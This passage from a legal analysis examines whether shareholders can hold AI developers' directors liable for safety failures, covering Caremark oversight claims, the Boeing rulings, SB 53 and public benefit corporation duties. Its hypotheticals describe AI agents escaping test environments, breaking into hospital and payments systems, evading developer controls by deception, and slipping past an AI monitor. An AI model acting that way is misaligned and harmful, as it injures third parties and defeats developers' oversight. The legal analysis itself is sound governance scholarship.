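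Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors were grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. The ruling alarmed directors and their insurers, and the next year Delaware allowed companies to add an exculpation clause to their charters. The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but it cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law.

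The table shows how the rule and the clause might apply to Amazon's directors after a harmful release, assuming Amazon's charter contains the clause.

| What the directors did | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Read the test results, questioned the safety staff and judged the risk acceptable | The business judgment rule protects them |
| Approved the release in ten minutes without asking whether the tests were finished | They may have breached the duty of care, but owe no damages |
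| Approved it to help a supplier in which most of them owned shares | They may owe damages for disloyalty |
| Approved it knowing that it broke the law | They may owe damages for bad faith |

Honest directors therefore rarely pay damages for carelessness about safety. The exculpation clause also makes it harder to start a suit. In *Zuckerberg*, the court held that a claim for which directors cannot owe damages does not make a demand futile. An Amazon shareholder who could show only carelessness would lose before the judge considered how careless the directors had been.

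A June 2026 ruling shows how demanding this is. A shareholder of a biotech company sued over its decision to abandon a stock market listing. Because the company's charter had an exculpation clause, he had to allege facts suggesting that each director acted in bad faith, and disagreeing with the board's decision was not enough, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026).

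The clause covers only damages, so a judge could still order a board to halt a release if a shareholder learned of the plan in time to sue. Since 2022, charters have also been able to protect senior officers, but not in derivative suits, so a chief executive who recklessly skipped the tests could owe Amazon damages even if the directors who approved the release did not.

### The duty to oversee

Many safety failures do not follow from any board decision. The directors may never have heard about the problem, or may have heard and done nothing. Shareholders can challenge this kind of failure with an oversight claim, also called a *Caremark* claim.

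Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholder suit that followed. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that will bring legal problems to their attention. He also called the claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (Ervine 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

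The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, liability requires that they knew they were not doing their job. Because this is a breach of the duty of loyalty, an exculpation clause does not protect them. AmSouth's directors had set up a reasonable system, so they won.

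Plaintiffs kept losing almost every such case until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. According to Exame, listeria in its products made eight people ill in 2015, and three of them died. The board had no committee on food safety and no process for hearing about it. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical", a phrase highlighted in Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. Judges later applied the idea to a drug company's compliance with medical regulations and to financial reporting at a car-parts company.

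Blue Bell made only ice cream, so its directors could hardly have overlooked the importance of food safety. Testing and containing models are probably just as central to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose whole business is AI. Amazon's directors could argue that their company does much more than AI, but that argument would be less convincing if they had already heard about escaped agents.

The duty also applies to officers. In *McDonald's* (2023), shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of harassing employees himself and ignoring complaints of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report them upwards. At an AI developer, the head of security might breach this duty by hiding from the board that models had repeatedly escaped. In a second ruling, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded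 to the warnings.

Shapira adds a third kind of oversight claim, that directors approved a business plan that relied on breaking the law. The leading example is *Massey Energy* (2011), about a coal company whose chief executive allegedly endangered miners to cut costs. Directors seldom admit to any of the three kinds of misconduct, so judges infer what they knew from how central the risk was, how clear the warnings were and how plainly the company broke the law.

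### Breaking the law and taking a risk

An oversight claim is much stronger if the directors ignored illegal conduct than if they accepted a business risk. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued over the bank's enormous losses on American mortgages, saying that its directors had ignored signs of a collapse. The judge dismissed the oversight claim. Lending against a falling housing market was unwise but lawful, and he thought it almost impossible for a court to decide in hindsight whether directors had weighed a risk properly.

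In 2022, a Delaware judge applied the same distinction to SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into its customers' systems. He wrote that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which they might be. He reasoned that how much a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business decision unless a law requires particular safeguards.

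Suppose Amazon's directors learn that its AI agents often get past their network restrictions, and put off better isolation until after the next release. If no law requires the better isolation, they have probably made a business judgment, even if the delay looks reckless after a hospital loses its records. But if one of the new AI statutes requires it, the delay could amount to knowingly breaking the law.

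The distinction is not always clear. An agent that enters a hospital's systems might cause its developer to break computer-crime or privacy laws, and directors who heard about several such intrusions would have a legal problem as well as a technical one. Courts also define a red flag as a sign that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which in principle could cover a grave danger that no statute addresses. So far, though, plaintiffs have had much more success when they could point to a law.

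### The two Boeing rulings

Zurn decided both main oversight cases against Boeing's directors. In the 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight software to push the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots lacked adequate training to override the software (Aneiros and Woody). In 2021 Zurn let most of the suit over the crashes proceed because the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021).

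Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. But according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, she found that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, so the shareholders did not have to make a demand. The directors settled before trial. The settlement required Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer to report to the board's aerospace safety committee, according to Exame. The board had set up that committee after the second crash.

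On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and the workers did not record the removal or have an inspector check their work. Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the accident.

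| | 2021 ruling | 2026 ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Door plug blew off, eight minor injuries |
| Main allegation | The board had no system for overseeing safety, then ignored warnings after the first crash | The board ignored dozens of warnings in its own reports and approved unsafe production targets |
| Board committee on aircraft safety | None until after the second crash | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
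| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular subject until after the second crash | Discussed at every meeting |
| Outcome | Suit against the directors proceeded | Suit dismissed |

The funds had obtained Boeing's records under Section 220 and spent 95 pages of their complaint describing warnings in reports to the board and its committees. Zurn repeated the defendants' line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought using the warnings this way turned good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

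She rejected the warnings about an inexperienced workforce, supplier defects and work done out of sequence because they concerned business risks. She rejected those about debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts and retaliation against inspectors because they had no proven link to the door plug.

The funds had a better argument about "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step or inspection. Directors learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 that workers were still violating the stamping rules. Managers had introduced training and simpler instructions, but according to the 2023 report, violations had held steady since 2021 and these efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn held that management was working on this continuing risk and that the board was not required to step in.

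Boeing's workers had made no record of removing the bolts, and the funds said that the board had been warned about this kind of omission. The directors had received reports that the Federal Aviation Administration had opened investigations and sent formal notices. But the funds could not show that the directors knew the notices were about removal records, so Zurn did not count the notices as red flags.

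This part of the ruling is worrying because it may discourage boards from asking questions. A director who read about an FAA notice and asked what it concerned would have learned about the missing records, and would have been easier to sue if nothing changed than a director who did not ask. A plaintiff could argue that deliberately not asking is also bad faith, but would need specific facts to support this.

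The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn found nothing like the lawbreaking alleged at Massey. Boeing had pushed back some of its targets when problems arose, which she saw as a sign of good faith. A federal court had already allowed claims that Boeing's directors misled investors about safety oversight, but she held that misleading investors about oversight is a different wrong from failing to oversee.

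Most of the directors did not face a substantial likelihood of liability, so they could decide for themselves whether Boeing should sue its officers. The claims against the officers therefore failed too, without a ruling on what any officer had done.

Exame attributes the contrast between the two rulings to what the board was doing and recording before each accident, not to how serious the accidents were. That fits the reasoning of Zurn, who treated the company's reforms as evidence that the directors were paying attention. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) had described the opposing argument that directors should face stiffer liability when a company reforms and then fails again.

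Other judges might have been less lenient. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast the decision with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank, in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that a series of warnings could together be a red flag even if no single warning was. The bank's directors had responded to the problem, but they took a year and a half to end the illegal practice while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. She thought that delay could show bad faith. The funds could not show that Boeing's directors had made such a choice. Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*, reports that the funds have since asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive their suit.

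### Whether the bar is too high

Lawyers who defend companies mostly welcomed the 2026 ruling. Wachtell Lipton (2026) argued that Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort, not to know everything or never be wrong. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing, point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that reports of general risks may show that an oversight system is working. If such reports could be used against directors, managers might write fewer of them.

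There is also an economic argument for deference. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of earning Amazon $200 million and a 10% chance of costing it $1 billion. On average Amazon gains

0.9 × $200 million − 0.1 × $1,000 million = $80 million.

Shareholders with many investments would want to go ahead. Directors who might have to repay the $1 billion, but would receive little of the $200 million, would refuse. A high bar for lawsuits lets directors take the risk that shareholders want.

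But this calculation leaves out harm to people whom Amazon never compensates. If the failure would also do them $2 billion of harm, society loses $120 million on average, although the release is still a good bet for Amazon. The argument is persuasive for an ordinary product whose maker pays for most of the damage it causes, but much weaker for an AI model that could cause far more damage than its developer could pay for.

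Critics of the high bar also worry that directors have reason to stay uninformed. Shapira sees oversight liability as a remedy for wilful blindness and for cosmetic compliance, meaning programmes that look good on paper but do little. Aneiros and Woody write that, for nearly two decades, the minimum courts required of boards was essentially "not nothing". The law has become stricter about whether a board has a reporting system, but judges still rarely ask whether the system works.

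Suppose Amazon's board hears every quarter that about 40 agents have escaped their tests. Each report comes with a new plan to prevent escapes, but the number never falls. Under the reasoning of the 2026 ruling, the directors would probably be safe from liability. They would be at greater risk if a law required them to stop the escapes and the minutes showed that they had delayed doing so to meet a launch date, as in the Regions Bank case.

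Judges are poorly placed to decide how many escapes are too many. That is a fair reason to leave most of these choices to the board, but a weaker one for dismissing a case before anyone has found out why the plans kept failing. Competition between states may also have contributed to the policy of deferring to directors. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* calls the Boeing ruling particularly significant at a time when other states are telling companies that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

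### Texas, Britain, Ireland and Australia

Texas is the most important of those rivals for AI, because SpaceX is incorporated there. The state's 2025 statute lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock, more than almost any investor would own. Texas also requires a written demand before nearly every derivative suit, so a SpaceX shareholder could not skip the demand by arguing that it would be futile. The 2025 law also generally requires a shareholder who challenges a listed company's directors to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

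Other common-law countries have their own barriers. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on companies that adopt AI, describes directors' duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover the technology but rarely enforced.

In Britain, a shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim. The judge must refuse if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue it. In some ways the British rules are more generous than Delaware's, since a shareholder can sue over wrongs that happened before she bought her shares, and a company cannot exempt its directors from liability for negligence. But the losing side usually pays the winner's legal costs. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked to sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. The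 High Court refused, partly because the directors had to balance many commercial considerations that a judge was not equipped to weigh. A judge would likely refuse a claim about when to release an AI model for the same reason.

Ireland still relies mainly on the nineteenth-century English case *Foss v. Harbottle*, under which only the company can normally sue over a wrong done to it. The main exception is for a fraud on minority shareholders by the people who control the company. This exception would probably not cover a board that was merely careless about testing.

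An Australian shareholder also needs a court's permission. She must show that the company probably won't sue, that she is acting in good faith, that the claim is in the company's best interests and that there is a serious question to be tried. Even if no shareholder can sue, Australia's corporate regulator can take directors to court for failing to exercise reasonable care, and ask for fines or a ban on managing companies. A director could face these penalties for a careless decision about AI safety.

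## When breaking a safety promise can become a breach of directors' duty

Suppose Alphabet's safety framework promised that the company would not release a model until its agents had gone 60 days without leaving their test environment. A competitor is about to launch, so the board approves a release after 20 days. Alphabet has broken its promise, but its directors have probably not breached their duties. The framework is a company policy, and a company can usually depart from its own policies. A judge would treat the release as a choice about how much testing to do and apply the business judgment rule.

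The directors would be at greater legal risk if they let Alphabet go on telling investors that it kept to the 60 days. But the claim against them would then be about deception, and they could avoid it by announcing the change.

A broken promise may count for more in a suit by someone the model has injured than in a shareholder's suit against the directors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common in the industry. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A hospital suing Alphabet could argue that 60 days was reasonable because Alphabet had chosen the figure. A shareholder would have to show much more than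 carelessness, since an exculpation clause normally frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

Shareholders also can't sue a company's directors over harm the company does to their other investments. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, argued in a lawsuit that Meta's directors should consider investors who own many companies and lose money when Meta damages the wider economy. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one corporation (ABC News, *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*). *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion* (Bainbridge, 2024) quotes Laster as writing that the point was so basic that no Delaware judge had needed to say it. If a release earned Alphabet $200 million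 and cost the other companies in an index fund $2 billion, the fund's savers would be worse off but would have no claim against Alphabet's directors for that loss.

### Statutes that make the promise binding

Three recent laws require the largest developers to do some of what they used to do voluntarily.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents |
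| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report safety incidents |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Test the most capable models, reduce the systemic risks they pose, and report serious incidents |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains. The developer's framework must address the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, so its duties begin before any public release. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Its rules presume that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Kierans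 and colleagues.

If the 60-day promise were part of Alphabet's framework under SB 53, a release after 20 days would break state law as well as company policy. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A release that brought in $200 million would still be profitable after the fine, but Delaware judges hold that directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law act in bad faith, even if the company profits. The business judgment rule and the exculpation clause would no longer protect them.

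However, SB 53 gives developers considerable discretion because they write the frameworks themselves. Alphabet could change 60 days to 20 before the release, as long as it published the new version with its reasons. It could also have promised only "appropriate" testing, a commitment that would be very hard to break. Making promises enforceable gives a company's lawyers a reason to want fewer, vaguer ones.

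Some escapes may also fall outside the reporting duty. One kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that left a badly configured test environment without deceiving anyone might not meet that description.

Not every violation proves bad faith. If a junior employee missed a reporting deadline, the directors would not have known about it. Stanford Law School contrasts a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 with one that did nothing after its lawyers explained the law. Both boards have governed badly, but only the second has a bad-faith problem.

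### A release after repeated warnings

Suppose Alphabet's agents leave their test environment in January, April and July 2028, and the company releases the model in September. In October the released agents break into a payments company, and Alphabet pays the payments company $500 million. A shareholder who has owned the stock throughout sues the directors. The table shows how her case would probably turn out under five versions of the facts.

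| What the board did before the release | Did the release knowingly break a law? | Would the suit survive a motion to dismiss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had no system for hearing about escapes | No | Possibly |
| Discussed each report, ordered fixes and judged the remaining risk acceptable | No | Very unlikely |
| Received the reports and did nothing | No | Probably not |
| Received the reports and a lawyer's warning that the release would violate SB 53, and did nothing | Yes | Probably |
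| Discussed the same warning and went ahead to meet the launch date | Yes | Very probably |

A board with no reporting system would look like the boards in the Blue Bell case and the first Boeing ruling. But those companies made physical products under established safety rules. Delaware judges have not automatically extended the "mission critical" idea to software, and Alphabet could point to a committee that reviews risks in general. The shareholder's case would be stronger if a statute required the company to control escapes and the board had no way to learn whether it did. A claim against an executive who had kept the reports from the directors might be easier to win than one against the directors.

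The claim that AI safety is mission critical should be more persuasive at Anthropic. thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the mechanisms by which they improve. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. If a company's future depends on AI that helps build better AI, its directors would struggle to argue that controlling that AI is a side issue.

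In the second version, the 2026 Boeing ruling would support the directors. They read the reports and acted, so the failure of the fixes would matter little.

If the board ignored the reports but the company broke no law, the SolarWinds decision, which the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, would count against the shareholder. She could reply that SolarWinds was the victim of outside criminals, whereas Alphabet's own product broke into someone else's systems. That difference might persuade a judge that the intrusion was illegal. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, and Alphabet did not intend its agents to attack the payments company. She would have to argue that after three escapes the directors knew what would happen.

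The fourth and fifth versions put directors at the most risk. The lawyer's warning would probably be among the board papers, which a shareholder can still obtain under Section 220. Careful discussion protects directors who make a lawful decision, but if the decision is unlawful, the minutes help prove the directors knew it was.

Even then, the shareholder would have to show that the breach caused the loss. The directors could argue that the agents would still have attacked the payments company after 60 days of testing, so breaking the promise cost Alphabet only the fine.

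The facts would be less clear if Alphabet had used another AI system to watch for escapes and that system had missed them. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that although directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them, they may have consciously ignored signs that the monitor was failing. Suppose reported escapes fell from 40 a quarter to five while complaints from outside companies rose. A board that welcomed the drop and did nothing more might be showing the conscious disregard that an oversight claim requires.

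### Disagreement over how far oversight law reaches

No Delaware court has ruled on whether directors must oversee the safety of advanced AI in this way. Matera thinks AI does not change the legal standard, only the evidence of good faith, such as records showing that the board had its monitoring systems validated and reviewed them regularly. On that view, an AI developer's directors are no more exposed to liability than an airline's or a bank's, provided they can show that they were attentive.

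Stanford Law School goes further and argues that boards of companies that use recursive self-improvement already risk liability. If directors know that a design will make a system impossible to monitor and approve it to save money, the lack of oversight is deliberate. They might, for example, approve switching off permanent logs because the logs slow the system down. But the argument depends heavily on treating safety as legal compliance. The more a board describes self-improvement in its records as a way to raise efficiency, the more the case resembles SolarWinds.

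*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, takes the broadest view of directors' liability. It suggests that the most severe AI risks might be the extreme case in which the SolarWinds judge could imagine holding directors liable even if the company broke no law. It would give weight to how much the company relies on AI and to nonbinding standards that call for action.

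SolarWinds is the main difficulty for that view. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such companies, but the shareholders still lost because they lacked evidence of bad faith. An AI disaster might be severe enough to sway a judge, but directors would be liable only if they had known of the danger and consciously disregarded it.

Some judges may be open to that argument. Investors sued Meta's directors for failing to deal with human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit* reports that, at a hearing on the case, Laster noted the debate over whether oversight duties cover business risks and said that if any business risk could trigger them, "a massive child porn problem might be a good one". His remark was not a ruling, and the conduct on Meta's platforms was criminal in any case.

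In the same hearing, the investors' lawyer listed shareholder resolutions among the red flags that Meta's directors had allegedly ignored. A nonbinding proposal on escaped agents could also be used as evidence that the directors knew about the problem. It would be stronger evidence if it cited particular incidents and the law they might have broken.

Helleringer and Möslein suggest that directors may one day have to use AI tools to count as properly informed under the duty of care. Even if judges agreed, an exculpation clause would normally prevent shareholders from recovering damages from directors who did not use them.

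### Derivative suits filed so far

No shareholder appears to have brought a derivative suit over how a frontier developer tests or contains its models. The AI suits of 2026 are about training data. In August a shareholder sued Apple's directors and executives, alleging that they had knowingly used copyrighted material to develop its AI services (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In November another shareholder accused Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voice recordings. The complaint says the result was a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

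Both suits allege that the company broke existing laws and that this exposed it to lawsuits from the people whose work or data it used. In most cases about business risk, plaintiffs have lacked these elements. A case over a safety failure would lack them too if the failure broke no law and nobody made the company pay for it.

Also in November, a shareholder sued Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders over children's safety, citing the company's settlement with the states (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). The case is about social media, but it suggests how a suit over AI might start. Regulators or victims would first make the company pay, and a shareholder would then try to recover the money from its leaders.

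### The balancing duty at a public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) requires the board, in running the company, to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, so this duty might seem to make safety claims against their directors easier.

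Section 365(b) makes that duty hard to enforce. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties when they make a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read that a model has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon, and that a three-month delay would cost $10 billion in sales. If they discuss both and choose to release the model, they have probably satisfied the statute, although another board might have waited.

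Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. An Anthropic founder with 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, could therefore vote on the release and still count as disinterested. Under the same subsection, without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under that default, directors who failed to balance at all would probably owe no damages if the charter contained such a clause, and a shareholder would have to ask the judge for an order instead.

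Anthropic's account of its own governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says Delaware law permits the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance these interests. The statute requires them to, but "permits" fairly describes how the law works in practice.

### The 2026 ruling on the sale of a PBC

On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware judge applied these protections to a change of control for the first time. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, needed money quickly to avoid breaching its debt agreements. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes how two of MPower's lenders offered new financing in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 a share that investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would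 raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote. MPower's chief executive and its lawyers had also recommended a vote, but the company did not hold one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and shareholders with about 30% of the stock sued.

Under the 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must try to get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty because they must balance price against other interests. The board of an AI developer that is a PBC could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer with stricter safety tests. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), Cook left open whether judges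 should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions, perhaps by asking whether the board's balancing was reasonable.

Cook did not need to settle that question because Section 365(b) protected the directors anyway. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and they criticised only how thoroughly it had looked for better offers. Cook suggested that under the closer form of review, the shareholders would have to show that the committee had unreasonably failed to inform itself about all three interests.

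If Anthropic's directors studied the sales forecasts carefully but never read the safety test results, they would have informed themselves about shareholders' finances but not about the people a model might harm. Read literally, Cook's approach might still treat them as informed. A later judge could easily reject that reading, since a board that has looked at only one set of interests cannot have balanced it against the other.

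The ruling also protects people who put pressure on a board. Section 365(b) treats directors who meet its conditions as having fulfilled their duties, so no one else can be liable for helping them commit a breach. If Anthropic's directors met those conditions, an investor who had urged them to release a model early would be safe from that kind of claim.

Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision, which might not survive an appeal. The shareholders had not asked for MPower's records before suing. They waited until a later brief to argue that no balancing had taken place, and they gave no specific facts to support it. Someone who obtained the board papers and found no mention of safety in them would have a better case.

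### Who owns enough stock to sue

Section 367 sets how much stock plaintiffs must own to sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they need the lesser of 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue. At Anthropic, $2 million is the lesser amount, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together at the offering price. The threshold would be harder to meet if a disaster lowered the share price. If the price had halved by the time they sued, they would need about 48,200 shares instead of 24,100.

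OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and Microsoft 27%, according to Fortune (2026), so either could sue alone. Many employees and smaller investors would have to combine their holdings. Once OpenAI lists its shares, the $2 million alternative will apply to its shareholders too.

Section 367 covers only suits to enforce directors' duty to balance interests. A shareholder who accused Anthropic's directors of knowingly violating SB 53 could argue that she was enforcing the ordinary duty of loyalty and so needed no minimum stake. That seems the better reading, although the directors might seek the protection of Section 365(b) by calling the violation part of a balancing decision. Section 365(b) does not expressly exclude illegal decisions, but a judge would probably be reluctant to treat breaking the law as a way of balancing interests.

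A board that never considered safety would also have trouble relying on Section 365(b), because the section protects decisions and the board would have made none about safety.

### Anthropic's charter and OpenAI's

Anthropic's directors must consider both safety and profit, but they may decide how to weigh them. According to CNA, the company warns in its listing documents that the board may resolve a conflict against shareholders. The duty to balance safety and profit does not require the board to do so.

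OpenAI's charter rules out that kind of weighing on safety and security issues, where its directors must "consider only the Mission", according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025). The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this rule a condition of their consent to the company's restructuring in October 2025.

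Suppose OpenAI's directors had to choose between delaying a model, at a cost of $10 billion, and releasing it with a small risk that it would help someone make a weapon. They would have to disregard the $10 billion, but they could still release the model if they believed this served the mission, perhaps because the revenue would pay for safety research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. A director who mainly wanted the money could give the same reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

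The rule covers decisions by a Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit's board. The committee can stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its members would break the rule if they let a release go ahead because of a sales target.

No court has decided how much of the usual protection OpenAI's directors would have in such a case. Section 365(b) protects decisions that involve balancing competing interests, but the charter forbids such balancing on safety. A plaintiff could argue that neither Section 365(b) nor Section 367's ownership threshold applies, because she would be enforcing the charter rather than the duty to balance. OpenAI could answer that the PBC statute still governs every decision its board makes.

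### Who can enforce each charter

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it against other interests | Consider only the mission |
| Shareholders | Can sue over the balance with $2 million of stock | Need 2% to sue over the balance; the threshold for the safety rule is unclear |
| Body that can replace directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of the board | The OpenAI Foundation, for the whole board |
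| State attorneys general | No comparable agreement | California and Delaware can go to court over the 2025 conditions |
| Members of the public | Cannot enforce it | Cannot enforce it |

The OpenAI Foundation seldom needs to sue, because it can both appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Delaware News (2025). But many of the same people can sit on both boards, which weakens this power. The 2025 conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two board members who were not also directors of the company. If the rest serve on both boards, most of the people deciding whether to discipline the company's directors would be judging themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

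The attorneys general have a role because the Foundation is a charity, and states supervise charities on the public's behalf. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the Foundation's board members must meet with the offices of the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it accepts any restriction on its powers over the company. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises.

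Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the agreements and considers the mission-only rule the most important. The two attorneys general can investigate without owning stock or showing that a demand on the board would be futile, so their oversight may be the strongest outside check on any frontier developer's board. But both are elected politicians with limited staff, and the public cannot make them act.

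Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so it has no equivalent supervisor to step in if its trustees tolerate directors who neglect safety.

Some scholars doubt that either structure can ensure safety. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI developers depend unusually heavily on scarce staff, many of them paid in stock, and on large technology companies. Both groups can pull a company away from its mission without casting a vote. Jesse Fried also thinks OpenAI's restructuring left the underlying problem unsolved, according to Fortune (2026). The Fortune article discusses a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that guardians of a company's mission will harm both investors and the mission itself.

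### Why the public has to sue over something else

Under Section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe a person no duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. This applies even to someone harmed by an AI model, whom the board may be supposed to consider. Therefore, no one can enforce the public benefit of "humanity" in Anthropic's charter except as a shareholder.

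This rule keeps judges from having to decide which litigants represent humanity's interests. If anyone affected by AI could sue Anthropic's directors, some people could sue to have a model released sooner and others to have it stopped. The drawback is that enforcement falls to shareholders, whose financial interests may favour the faster release.

Members of the public have used other laws. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports. The groups want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They are suing under California's unfair business practices law and public nuisance law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so they do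 not have to own stock or show what any director knew.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general did so in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October over alleged harm to users, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court could grant such an order without finding that any director had breached a duty to OpenAI.

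## What derivative suits change

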